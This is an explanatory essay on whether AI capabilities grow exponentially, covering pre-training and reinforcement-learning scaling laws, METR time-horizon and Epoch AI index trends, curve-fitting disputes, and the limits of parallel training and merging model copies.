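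Ord accepts much of this. He writes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that financial returns might even grow faster than the resources invested. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that there may be thresholds, so that a $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query can't, but its author isn't sure they exist.

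The reply refutes the claim that scaling must be useless because the loss barely moves. It doesn't show that learning is exponential, since the loss still follows a power law, and it is weaker when the measure is already a useful ability. Ord's other main example is OpenAI's model o1, whose accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

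### Reinforcement learning

The laws above describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An RL score such as the share of maths problems solved has a maximum, so researchers have tried describing progress with different curves.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on the question. They fitted

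R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s),

where R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL compute C, R₀ its share at the start, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s the steepness. With s = 1, twice C_mid yields 67% of the possible gain, four times yields 80%, and eight times yields 89%.

This curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute. Its early gains therefore follow a power law, proportional to C^s, rather than the near-exponential growth of an ordinary logistic curve. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap also shrinks as a power law, so no part of the curve is exponential in compute.

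Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision alone raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The ceiling also depends on the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, a larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A plateau in one run is therefore the limit of that model and method, and a later system may exceed it.

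It can be hard to tell in advance whether a training run will plateau. Meta has reported that its model Muse Spark improved in proportion to the logarithm of RL steps, without levelling off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this log-linear law with the saturating one on two runs of their own. Both laws fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When the team extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off. The log-linear law can't hold indefinitely for a score that stops at 100%, and while it does hold, each equal gain requires multiplying the compute.

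Cheng and colleagues also found that RL often raised a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the number of maths problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, both measures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. They show mathematically that both patterns can arise when training only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Higher scores after RL therefore don't establish whether the model has learned new ways of reasoning.

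Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied RL outside language models in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), where they trained agents to play games. Raw game scores were hard to extrapolate, so they compared agents on identical copies of each game and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. The rating rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot, and by about 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with a 241-point lead wins about 80% of comparisons, or four to one. An agent's odds against a fixed opponent therefore quadruple with each tenfold increase in compute, so they follow a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.6. The predictions held for runs with up to 100 times more compute. In Craftax, however, the best model size at first shrank as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting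 scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

RL also has to be weighed against letting a model think for longer. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute. He expects such increases in RL to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited, that RL has probably become more efficient since the models in those charts, and that RL can make some tasks possible that no amount of extra thinking would have solved. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but both accept that more inference compute is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer.

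### Where error does fall exponentially

Exponential rates of learning do exist in machine learning, under conditions that the training of language models doesn't meet.

One of the three rates in the theory of Bousquet and colleagues is exponential. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 candidate rules and every wrong one errs on at least 1% of cases. The chance that at least one wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × 0.99^n, which is about 4% for 1,000 examples and 0.03% for 1,500. Each further 500 examples divide this bound by about 150. The slowest of the three rates, "arbitrarily slow", means that however slow a rate one names, no algorithm can guarantee a faster one for every data source. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves the same three-way division for any fixed number of possible answers. Predicting the next token is such a problem, with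 about 50,000 possible answers in Kaplan's models. But both theorems require that the candidate rules include some with error arbitrarily close to zero. Text has no such rules, for the same reason that E is above zero in Hoffmann's formula.

Active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, can also be exponentially fast. Suppose the learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where the answer is always "no" below the threshold and always "yes" above it. Asking about the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time, so ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size. A learner given randomly placed examples needs roughly a thousand of them for the same precision. The exponential speed requires reliable answers, freedom to ask about any point, and a rule simple enough that each answer eliminates half of the remaining possibilities. If the answer is "no"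 everywhere except in one narrow, unknown interval, the active learner has to search for that interval and loses most of its advantage.

Data pruning applies a similar idea to existing data by discarding the examples that would teach the model least. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) examined whether pruning could make error fall faster as the amount of data grows. According to the summary in *Neural networks* (2023), the paper showed that the error of a perceptron, a very simple network, can fall faster than a power law in the number of examples kept, and can approach an exponential decline with a good way of scoring examples. Error also fell faster than a power law in larger image-recognition networks, including on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

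The main difficulty is the scoring method. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example separately generally fail once they keep 30% of the data or less, and that most then do worse than random selection. Even a good score doesn't reduce the number of examples that have to be collected. On the dial, the two examples closest to the hidden point contain all the information that a thousand random ones do, but someone has to collect the thousand to find those two. The error then falls very fast per example kept, but no faster than before per example collected.

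A further case comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding a function's lowest point. Gradient descent, the basic method behind neural-network training, repeatedly takes a step downhill. Suppose the function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, with curvature of at least some m > 0, and suppose its curvature never exceeds M. With steps of size 1/M, each step multiplies the remaining height above the minimum by at most 1 − m/M. If M is 1,000 times m, the height halves at least once every 693 steps, however close the minimum is. Specialists call this exponential decline "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the height falls along a straight line.

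The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex, and even a simple bowl with a flat enough bottom, such as x⁴, slows gradient descent to a power law. Liu and Gore think something similar happens in language models, which use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. They argue that as the probability of one option approaches 1, the slope that drives learning fades as a power law, and so does the loss. This explanation isn't settled, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear.

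An exponential fall in error can be made to look like exponential growth. If every 1,000 examples halve the error rate, they also double the average number of questions between mistakes. For someone who needs reliability on that one task, this is a real exponential gain. But the learner gains no abilities beyond the task, and its share of correct answers can rise only by the share it still gets wrong. What it has learned doesn't speed up later learning either, because each example removes the same percentage of the remaining error. In active learning, data pruning and gradient descent, as in Bousquet's theory, the exponential describes how quickly a learner approaches a limit set by the problem.

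Psychologists have a related dispute about whether people improve with practice according to a power law or exponentially toward a limit. Averaging across people makes this hard to settle. Suppose one person's errors halve every session and another's halve every ten sessions. Each improves exponentially, but their average error falls by 28% in the first session and only 7% in the tenth, which looks more like a power law. Liu and Gore describe a similar idea as the mainstream explanation of neural scaling laws. In this explanation, predicting text takes many skills, some much more common than others, and a model learns the common ones first, so its overall loss can follow a power law. They reject this explanation for current language models because, in their account, a power law appears even without such differences in frequency.

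## What do the historical trends show?

Public data clearly support the claim that the inputs to AI grow exponentially (sense 3). They support the claim of exponential gains from one system to the next (sense 2) only on some scales. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, while Epoch AI's index has risen closer to a straight line. Both began rising faster around 2024, and researchers disagree about which curve they now follow.

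### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it doubles about every five months and grows about 3,000-fold in five years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's data, cites a lower historical estimate of three to four times a year, or between 240-fold and 1,000-fold over five years. Both estimates describe exponential growth.

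Better methods add to this, though nobody can observe their contribution directly. Estimates based on how well models predict text put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 3x. Estimates based on how much less compute a recent model needs to match an older model's benchmark score put it between 16x and 60x. Benchmark scores also benefit from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which a text-prediction measure largely misses. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, which lets a developer catch up with less compute but doesn't take it beyond the best existing model.

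Converting improvements into equivalent compute widens the gap further, turning a modest disagreement about how much methods have improved into a large one about efficiency. Under the re-estimated Hoffmann formula, the removable part of the loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.18. A method that cuts this part by 20% is therefore equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute, and one that cuts it by 40% is equivalent to using about 18 times as much.

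Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as estimated, effective compute grows 15-fold a year on the low estimate of efficiency gains and at least 80-fold on the high ones.

### The index and the time horizon

The ECI has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI reports that its internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

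Scores rose more slowly before. GPT-4 scores 125.8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later in June 2024, scores 130, a rise of a little over three points a year. GPT-5 came about 14 months after that and scores 150, a rise of nearly 18 points a year. The earlier comparison of GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 showed a steady pace because it averaged the slower and faster periods together. Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to about April 2024.

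METR's horizon trend also depends on the start date chosen. In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

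The first row of new figures still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

The three periods give different doubling times, which suggests that the horizon didn't grow at a constant rate. This isn't yet evidence that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A single speed-up in 2024 would produce the same pattern, because each later period contains a larger share of the fast years.

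Part of the difference also comes from the tasks. The new estimates lower the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raise GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The tasks can't explain the whole fall from 165 days to 131, because METR also switched testing software, which had a smaller effect, and the old and new trends since 2023 don't use exactly the same models. METR's intervals for the two figures also overlap (129 to 211 days for the old one and 107 to 161 for the new one).

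### How exponential inputs produce a straight line

The ECI's straight line and the exponential growth of compute are compatible. Suppose a score S rises by b points every time effective compute C doubles:

S = a + b log₂ C.

If C grows by a factor g each year from a starting value C₀, then C = C₀g^t, and

S = (a + b log₂ C₀) + (b log₂ g)t.

Everything in the first bracket is constant, so the score rises by the same b log₂ g points every year. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is 3.9 doublings, so an ECI gain of 14.5 points a year works out to 3.7 points per doubling.

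The same reasoning implies that the time horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every five ECI points double the horizon. At 14.5 points a year, the horizon would then double about every 126 days. With 4.1 points per doubling, the rate from the comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, it would double every 103 days. Both figures fall between METR's doubling-time estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially without any gain speeding up the next one, as long as inputs grow exponentially and each doubling of inputs adds the same number of points.

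This is only a consistency check, because the 3.7 points came from the trend they are meant to explain. The 2024 speed-up needs a further explanation, since *METR Time Horizons* points out that the horizon began to grow faster without a matching rise in the growth of compute costs. In the formula, this means that either each doubling of effective compute added more points or algorithmic efficiency grew faster. If b stayed the same and the yearly gain in the score doubled, effective compute would have had to grow 225-fold (15²) a year. With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have had to grow 45-fold, which is within the range of the high estimates based on recent models and benchmark scores.

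### The precision of the horizon figures

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made every model's fitted success rate decline too gradually as tasks got longer. This exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times above predate the correction, but it would change them only slightly. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about six times in eighteen months. Cutting the final horizon by 20% removes a third of one doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 94 days.

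The limited supply of long tasks matters more. No task takes a person longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in this collection, but only 7 hours 11 minutes with METR's public tasks left out. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, in May, it also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

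METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons, because the doubling time stays the same if every estimate of how long humans take on a task is off by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

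An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. If METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and the true horizon has grown faster than METR's graph shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. METR describes a bias in the opposite direction. The largest values in any set of noisy estimates tend to be too large, so its longest tasks are probably shorter than it estimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

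Equal multiples of human time may also be unequal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how one converts into the other. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth that followed may reflect this easier range. But that can't explain all of the growth. METR's January figures rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is a doubling about every 3.7 months, entirely above the 30-minute mark.

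The 2025 data have a different weakness. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved that year, so success on a few of them could shift the whole trend line.

### Which curves fit the data?

Three groups have compared curves, each with a method suited to a different question. METR found that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the logistic curve because it sees no slowdown, and because small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when the fit uses only the early part of the curve.

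Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves forecast four measures of AI capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the procedure.

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The comparison uses the logarithm of the horizon, so for that measure the two lines represent exponentials with different doubling times. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit individual measures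 nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

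The comparison provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming, because none of the eight curves levels off and six of them can only stay straight or bend upwards.

### Testing the sigmoid forecast

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic (or sigmoid) curve, which levels off, and its forecast can be checked against later models. The curve was steepest, and therefore at half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. In the METR figures they used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes that April and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. The curve passes close to these points, so half its ceiling should lie between those values, and the full ceiling between about 3.1 and 4.6 hours.

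The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast, though Claude Opus 4.5 alone was not enough to reject it. That model came out within days of the newest one in the paper's data and reached 4.8 hours on the same older tasks, with an interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the newer tasks. GPT-5 scores 55% higher on those tasks, so a fair comparison might raise the sigmoid's ceiling to about 7 hours. Twelve hours is still well above that, although the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval is not. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the newer tasks, METR's 196-day doubling time predicts 7 hours by the date of Opus 4.6, and its 89-day doubling time predicts just under 10. Both predictions were too low, but they were much closer than the sigmoid, which should already have been flattening below 5 hours.

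Ge and colleagues propose a second model, which has held up better so far. It treats capability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the base model's curve stopped steepening in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve will do so in June 2026. New techniques can keep total growth looking exponential for a while, even though each one levels off. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. METR's November update and the continuing rise of the ECI show no sign of a plateau, but a few months of noisy data are not a strong test.

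They prove a mathematical result narrower than the idea, which is that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, then by smaller and smaller percentages, and finally levels off. In the proof, all the techniques are present from the beginning, so the percentage growth never rises. The model can reproduce a speed-up like the one in 2024 only if a new technique arrives late, and it can't predict when the next one will arrive.

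### The case for superexponential growth

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, reports the main theoretical argument for a shrinking doubling time. He says many people expect that once a system can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks, the same skills will be enough for tasks of several months. Each doubling of the horizon would then need less new ability than the one before. A commenter on the piece objects that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically direct a multi-year project of a million lines of code, because the longer job calls for different skills.

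The early 2026 data seemed to support the argument. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, which he counted as six months of progress in two. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the figure on METR's chart as 4 hours, which is less than Todd expected but several times Opus 4.6's roughly one hour. Todd himself favoured more ordinary explanations, either a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't repeat. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, close to the existing trend.

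Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, calls growth superexponential when the third derivative of capability is positive, meaning that acceleration is increasing. But an ordinary exponential e^(kt) also meets this criterion, since its third derivative is k³e^(kt). So does t³, even though its doubling time keeps getting longer. The doubling time of a quantity y shrinks only when its percentage growth rate rises, which requires y × y″ > (y′)². Orban acknowledges that his criterion doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times. He tried his detection method only on simulated data, where it found 85% to 95% of the programmed accelerations, and he says it can't be tested on real capabilities until suitable data are available.

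### Why short series can't settle the dispute

The percentage gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it started out as depends only on how near the curve is to its ceiling. If E is that exponential and K is the ceiling, the logistic value is

y = E / (1 + E/K), which means that y/E = 1 − y/K.

A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below an exponential with the same beginning. Suppose the true horizon is 12 hours and will never exceed 120. The exponential would have reached 13.3 hours, which is well within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its 12-hour model. The exponential would be twice as high as the logistic curve only when the true horizon reached 60 hours, half its ceiling. If the initial doubling time is four months, that would happen about a year later.

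Superexponential growth is just as hard to detect. If a horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, then after a year the horizon is about 32% above an ordinary exponential with a four-month doubling time, again within the error of a single measurement. But its doubling times add up to only 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on), so it reaches infinity by then, while the ordinary exponential has doubled ten times.

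Adding more models to the data narrows the uncertainty about the past slope. It helps less with forecasting, because a curve's ceiling has almost no effect on the data while the curve is still far below it.

### Reliability and real work

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores the tasks, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and no other agents get in the way. METR acknowledges that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of running automatic tests. METR's November update reports that staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

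Naam compares the trend with actual research work. After adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he finds that its systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google's systems reach the same success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's gap appears to have widened from about 16-fold earlier in 2026, although OpenAI has changed its method since then. A widening gap would mean that the benchmark's doubling time doesn't apply to research work.

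The raw results suggest that this depends heavily on the chosen success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can fit METR's success curve to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

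| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, rough estimate | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon, rough estimate | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolations because each curve has only two points. The Russian report also includes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

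### Causes and slower inputs

The trend alone doesn't show why capability has risen since 2024, because the possible causes, including compute, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and AI's help with research, all grew together. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of a recent 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute.

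*METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly while it used only a small share of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute. The post therefore forecasts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave the horizon about ten times longer than doubling every seven months would have. The November update doesn't yet show this slowdown, but the forecast covers another year.

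If the logarithmic relation between compute and scores holds, slower growth in effective compute would reduce the ECI's slope without stopping its rise. If effective compute grew fourfold a year instead of fifteenfold, the ECI would rise about 7 points a year instead of 14.5. At five points per doubling, the horizon would still grow exponentially, doubling every eight months. If effective compute grew by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, the ECI's yearly gain would shrink over time. The horizon would then follow a power law in time, and its doubling time would keep increasing.

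## Do parallel copies multiply learning?

Past trends can't show whether one gain speeds up the next, so the case for compounding needs a mechanism. The simplest candidate is copying. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes how copies can share what they learn in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Many copies of a digital AI can run on different hardware and see different data. Each computes a change to its weights, and then all of them adopt the average of those changes. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, add that a digital copy keeps everything the original has learned, and that developers can start or stop copies as needed.

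A thousand copies can share the work of one training run, gather experience separately after deployment, or make a thousand attempts at the same problem. All three bring gains, but with different limits.

### Splitting one training run

Training alternates between processing a group of examples, called a batch, and updating the weights. The computer uses each batch to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss fastest.

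Data parallelism divides this work among copies of the model. Every copy starts a step with the same weights and calculates a gradient from its own share of the batch. The chips then exchange and average these gradients, and every copy applies the same update, so the copies stay identical. A thousand copies therefore act as one learner that processes a thousand times as much data before each update.

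Reading more helps because a gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all the data. Averaging removes noise, but once the estimate is nearly exact, further examples barely change it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, express the trade-off as

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S is the number of training steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples needed. S_min is the smallest possible S, achieved with very large batches, and E_min is the smallest possible E, achieved with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

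Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples, so its critical batch size is 1,000. Each copy handles 100 examples per step, and communication takes no time.

| Copies | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 10 |
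| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion | 10.9 |

Ten copies make training 5.5 times faster. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 uses nine times as much computation but shortens training by only another 8%.

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a share f of a job can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, n processors speed it up by a factor of

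1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

With f = 10/11, this formula reproduces the speed-ups in the table. One eleventh of the work is sequential, so the job can never run more than 11 times faster, however many copies take part. The sequential part is the chain of updates, since each gradient depends on the weights that the previous update produced.

### How many copies can real training use?

Large training runs can use many copies at once. McCandlish and colleagues found that training could usefully process batches of tens of thousands of images for ImageNet and millions of game moments for agents that play Dota 2. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that raising a small language model's batch from 256,000 tokens to 2 million changed the best achievable loss by no more than 0.004. Eight times as many copies could therefore have shared that run with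 almost no extra data.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly. They trained saved versions of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for another 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that left the loss nearly unchanged. The limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, they trained the smaller model with 43% fewer steps and got a slightly lower loss.

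They also found that the noise measure McCandlish and colleagues used to predict the limit underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. According to *OpenGNS* (2026), some researchers define the critical batch size as the point where efficiency drops to 50%, while others allow only 20% overhead. Under the formula above, the 20% rule gives a batch one-fifth as large.

More data raises the limit, so larger runs can use more copies, but they also need more sequential updates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate in which the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of the number of training tokens. By that estimate, ten times the data allows a batch about three times as large but still requires 3.4 times as many sequential steps.

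### Communication and latency

The table ignored communication between copies, which have to exchange gradients at every step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that each copy receives almost two numbers per parameter at each step. Developers also split individual layers across chips, and those chips must exchange results while they process a single batch.

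Each exchange takes some minimum time, which limits the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* considers a model with 120 layers and four exchanges per layer in each step. At 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allow at most 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 7 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Extra chips can't get past this "latency wall" because they don't make the exchanges faster.

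Efficiency should suffer much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, chips would spend a substantial part of a three-month run waiting for data. If batch size can grow as the 0.47 power of the amount of data, that threshold rises to about 3 × 10^30. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower threshold is 40 times that, which training runs would reach in a little over two years if they grew fivefold a year. Both thresholds are model-based estimates from 2024, and larger batches, shallower models or faster connections would raise them.

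Breakdowns also get worse with scale. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and in ordinary data parallelism one failed chip can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, simulated such a cluster. A conventional system that could drop failed chips and carry on spent 58% of its time on useful work. Eight groups of chips that trained separately and periodically merged their results spent 88%. This kind of training also has to solve the main problem of deployed copies, which is how to combine what separate learners have learned.

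### Merging what separate copies have learned

Deployed copies of a model normally learn nothing permanent from their work, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can pool the copies' experience by training one model on records of all their work, or by training each copy on its own experience and then merging the weights.

A copy's records may leave out the information behind its decisions. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching another agent's behaviour can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. Suppose a copy reads a customer's file, offers the right refund and saves only the conversation. The record then contains a confident answer without the reason for it, and a model trained on it may learn to offer refunds without checking the file.

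Averaging weights has a different problem, because the average of two good networks can be a bad network. Suppose a network outputs the product of its two weights. One copy learns the weights 1 and 6, and another learns 6 and 1, so both correctly output 6. Averaging them gives the weights 3.5 and 3.5, which output 12.25.

Averaging can also dilute rare lessons. If only one copy in 1,000 encounters an important exception, averaging shrinks its correction to a thousandth of its size. Adding the changes together would preserve that correction, but it would also multiply by 1,000 any change that all the copies share. If two copies' lessons require moving the same weight in opposite directions, neither method can make both changes.

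Federated learning, in which phones or other devices train on their own data and send back only changes to the weights, limits these problems by merging often. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind researchers, applies the idea to large language models. Every copy starts from the same weights θ and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, often in the hundreds. If copy m ends with weights θ_m, the average change across M copies is

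Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).

A second optimiser then treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ, and the copies start again from the result. This optimiser has momentum, so it carries over part of its earlier updates. The inventors found that this worked much better than simply averaging the weights.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that synchronising a 671-billion-parameter model after every batch over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo lets copies train alone for 500 steps at a time, which reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 500 with only a small loss of performance.

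It is less clear how much merging reduces training efficiency. Epoch AI infers from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation implies that a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a centralised one, so the 10,000 groups would achieve what about 1,700 could without the penalty. The Google team, however, found almost no penalty with eight groups. Its 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% for conventional training, and results were also comparable at 9 billion parameters. Neither result comes from a test with anywhere near thousands of groups.

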